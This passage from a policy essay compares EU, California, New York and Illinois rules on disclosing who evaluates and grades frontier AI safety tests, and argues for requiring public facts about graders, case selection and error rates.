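The AI Office receives the model report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public may receive much less, because a developer has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. Similarly, clinical trial guidelines ensure that an adjudication committee's charter exists, but not that readers see it.

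Outside evaluators may tell the public more themselves. The code lets evaluators who test a model before release control publication of their findings, subject to existing confidentiality obligations. Developers must also give some independent evaluators free access to models already on the market, and must publish the criteria for choosing them. A developer can't delay or block publication of these evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

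### California and New York: the "extent" of outside involvement

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less detail but makes the disclosure public. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law's main disclosure rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. When such a company releases a model, it must publish a transparency report, which can form part of a system card. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

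SB 53 doesn't define the "extent" of outside evaluators' involvement, which could mean the number of evaluators, the hours they spent or the share of tests they ran. A company could probably comply by writing that one outside firm had tested the model for biological risks, without naming the firm or describing its access. It could also report that it had used no outside evaluators, because the law doesn't require any. The company's safety framework, a separate document, must describe its approach to using third parties.

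The rules on redaction are better than those in some of the evaluators' contracts. A company may remove trade secrets and information that could threaten security or public safety, but it must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. These rules do little to show who the graders were or what rubric they used, because the law doesn't require a company to include that information, so it can leave it out without redacting anything.

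SB 53 also requires companies to send a state emergency office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public transparency reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators, but California also relies on confidential reports for internal use.

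New York's RAISE Act adds little on disclosing who graded safety evaluations or with what inputs. The legislature amended the act in 2026, and according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California now require identical transparency reports. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

New York has a new oversight office within its Department of Financial Services. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the regulator may add reporting requirements, so the state might be able to require information about graders without passing another law.

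New York and California both considered going further by requiring audits. New York's RAISE Act originally required large developers to hire outside auditors, and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that an earlier version of California's SB 53 required annual audits from 2030. Neither final law includes these requirements. A later New York State Senate bill would bring back outside verifiers.

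### Illinois: an audit, and a disagreement over its scope

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which it enacted in 2026. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Its requirement for transparency reports uses the same phrase about the "extent" of outside involvement.

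Under the Illinois law, the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, adds that the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer except its fee, which can't depend on the result. The audit report must list the audit personnel and the procedure for handling conflicts of interest. The developer has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

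Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that the report must carry the lead auditor's signature and state the methodology and the "nature of the information reviewed". According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

Law firms disagree about what the auditor has to check. DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, whereas Skadden and Latham & Watkins describe one that covers the Act's requirements generally. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits that examine "model risks and mitigations", which sounds broader. The difference could matter for grading, because an auditor who checks only the framework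 might never check the claims in a transparency report about outside evaluators. But California put the duties on frameworks and transparency reports in the same section, and if Illinois did the same, an audit of that section would cover both.

On either of the narrower readings, this is an audit of *compliance*. If a company's framework promises that outside toxicologists will grade its chemical tests, the auditor can look for records showing that they did. A framework that promises only "rigorous testing" gives the auditor no specific commitment about graders to check. The law also calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but several of the risks concerned do not yet have settled methods of measurement.

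### California's auditor register and the White House Accord

California returned to the subject in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for private bodies, approved by the state's attorney general, to certify AI models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, which could help companies find an auditor and let the public see who is in the business. The register doesn't show who graded a particular test or what material they had, so readers would still need to get that from the report on that test.

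The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 is a voluntary agreement, not a law. Its signatories promise to use outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord doesn't specify what makes an auditor independent, which records the auditor sees, or how much the public learns about the result. A signatory could fulfil the promise with anything from a short document review to months of work inside the company.

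### The requirements compared

The table covers the four texts with specific disclosure rules, and combines California's with New York's because their transparency reports are the same.

| | EU code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary; Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act began in August | SB 53 in force; RAISE Act amended, due to start January 2027 | Enacted; due to start January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
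| Identity of evaluators | Their available reports | "Extent" of involvement only | "Extent" of involvement; names of audit personnel |
| Qualifications | Reasons for choosing outside evaluators | Not required | Auditor must be competent |
| Payment | Not required, but evaluators must not depend on the developer financially | Not required | Auditor's fee can't depend on the result |
| Access and records | Access and resources given to internal and outside teams | Not required | Nature of the information the auditor reviewed |
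| Individual graders | How the developer scored tests | Not required | Not required |
| Cases and case files | Description of tests; five or more random samples from each | Not required | Not required |
| Who sees it | AI Office; a summary for the public if necessary | The public | The public, with redactions |

### Why the organisation's name isn't enough

Most of these rules apply to the organisation that evaluates or audits, which can mislead when someone else grades the results. In Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company, apparently Google DeepMind, explains how it works with outside testers. The outside organisations chose their own methods and tested the model. The company's internal experts then reviewed the model's outputs and rated how severe the harm was, so employees graded at least some of the results.

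A company may have a good reason to let a single internal team rate the findings of several outside testers, since the team can put them all on one scale. But under the California and New York laws, the company could truthfully report that several outside organisations had tested its model, and many readers would assume that those organisations had also judged the results. In Illinois, an auditor might discover who assigned the ratings, but the audit report would have to name the auditor's own personnel and not necessarily the employees who did the rating. Only the EU code seems to require the developer to describe how it scored the evaluations. That description goes to the AI Office, and the public summary can leave it out.

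The rules require even less disclosure about how cases reached the grader. The closest US wording is Illinois's "nature of the information reviewed", but a true answer could still hide a serious gap. For example, after their second visit to OpenAI, the Hugging Face investigators could have accurately described their information as "agent transcripts and messages supplied by the company", and a reader would not have learned that most of the attack was missing. A useful rule would also require the auditor to report who selected the records and whether anyone had checked that they were complete.

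### Should the law require more detail about grading?

California's legislature found in SB 53 that not all developers' voluntary reporting was consistent or sufficient, which is one argument for requiring disclosure by law. Voluntary disclosure can also put the most open company at a disadvantage. A developer that publishes its auto-grader's error rate invites criticism, while a rival that publishes only its percentage score looks more certain. Requiring both to publish the error rate would remove the rival's advantage.

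SB 53 may add to this problem. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that volunteers details about graders therefore takes on a small legal risk that it could avoid by being vague. If the details were required, the same rule would help readers, because specific claims are easier to prove false.

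Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* supports outside evaluation partly because it builds trust that results are objective. This argument is sound when outsiders make the judgements, but the trust may be misplaced when the developer's employees do the grading. In that case, a rule that requires disclosure only of the outsiders' involvement could make the public more confident than it should be.

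The strongest argument against detailed rules is that testing methods change faster than laws. A law requiring the names and degrees of human graders would be of little use when an AI model did the grading. A law requiring Cohen's kappa could encourage companies to report a statistic that looks respectable even though a third of the auto-grader's flags are wrong. The EU code deals with this by requiring "state-of-the-art" evaluations instead of listing methods, but that standard is harder to enforce because companies and regulators can disagree about what it means.

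Another objection is that there are too few qualified auditors. California's lawmakers took this seriously when they proposed waiting until 2030, and Illinois has allowed about a year and a half. But the objection applies to hiring an outsider and has little force against disclosure, since a company that grades its tests with its own staff can report that without finding an auditor.

Cost is also a weak objection to requiring disclosure. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the code's chairs said they drafted the safety chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. These companies already know who graded their tests. Smaller developers could need an exemption. The American laws largely provide one through their revenue threshold, and the EU code does so by letting small companies shorten their reports.

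Confidentiality is a better reason to limit what a law makes public, since some rubrics and graders' names are too sensitive to publish. Lawmakers could combine the two existing models by requiring a short public statement and sending the sensitive material to a regulator. The public statement could include how many people or which AI model graded the test, who employed any human graders, who chose the cases, what the graders saw, and how many errors a check found. The regulator would receive the rubric, the graders' identities, and a random sample of answers with the original verdicts.

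The statute should probably specify those few public facts and leave the choice of statistics and sample sizes to a regulator, which can update them more easily. The facts would apply equally to a panel of physicians and an auto-grader, so they shouldn't become outdated quickly. One state's law might be enough, because a company that has to publish this information on its website for Illinois or New York can't keep it from readers elsewhere.
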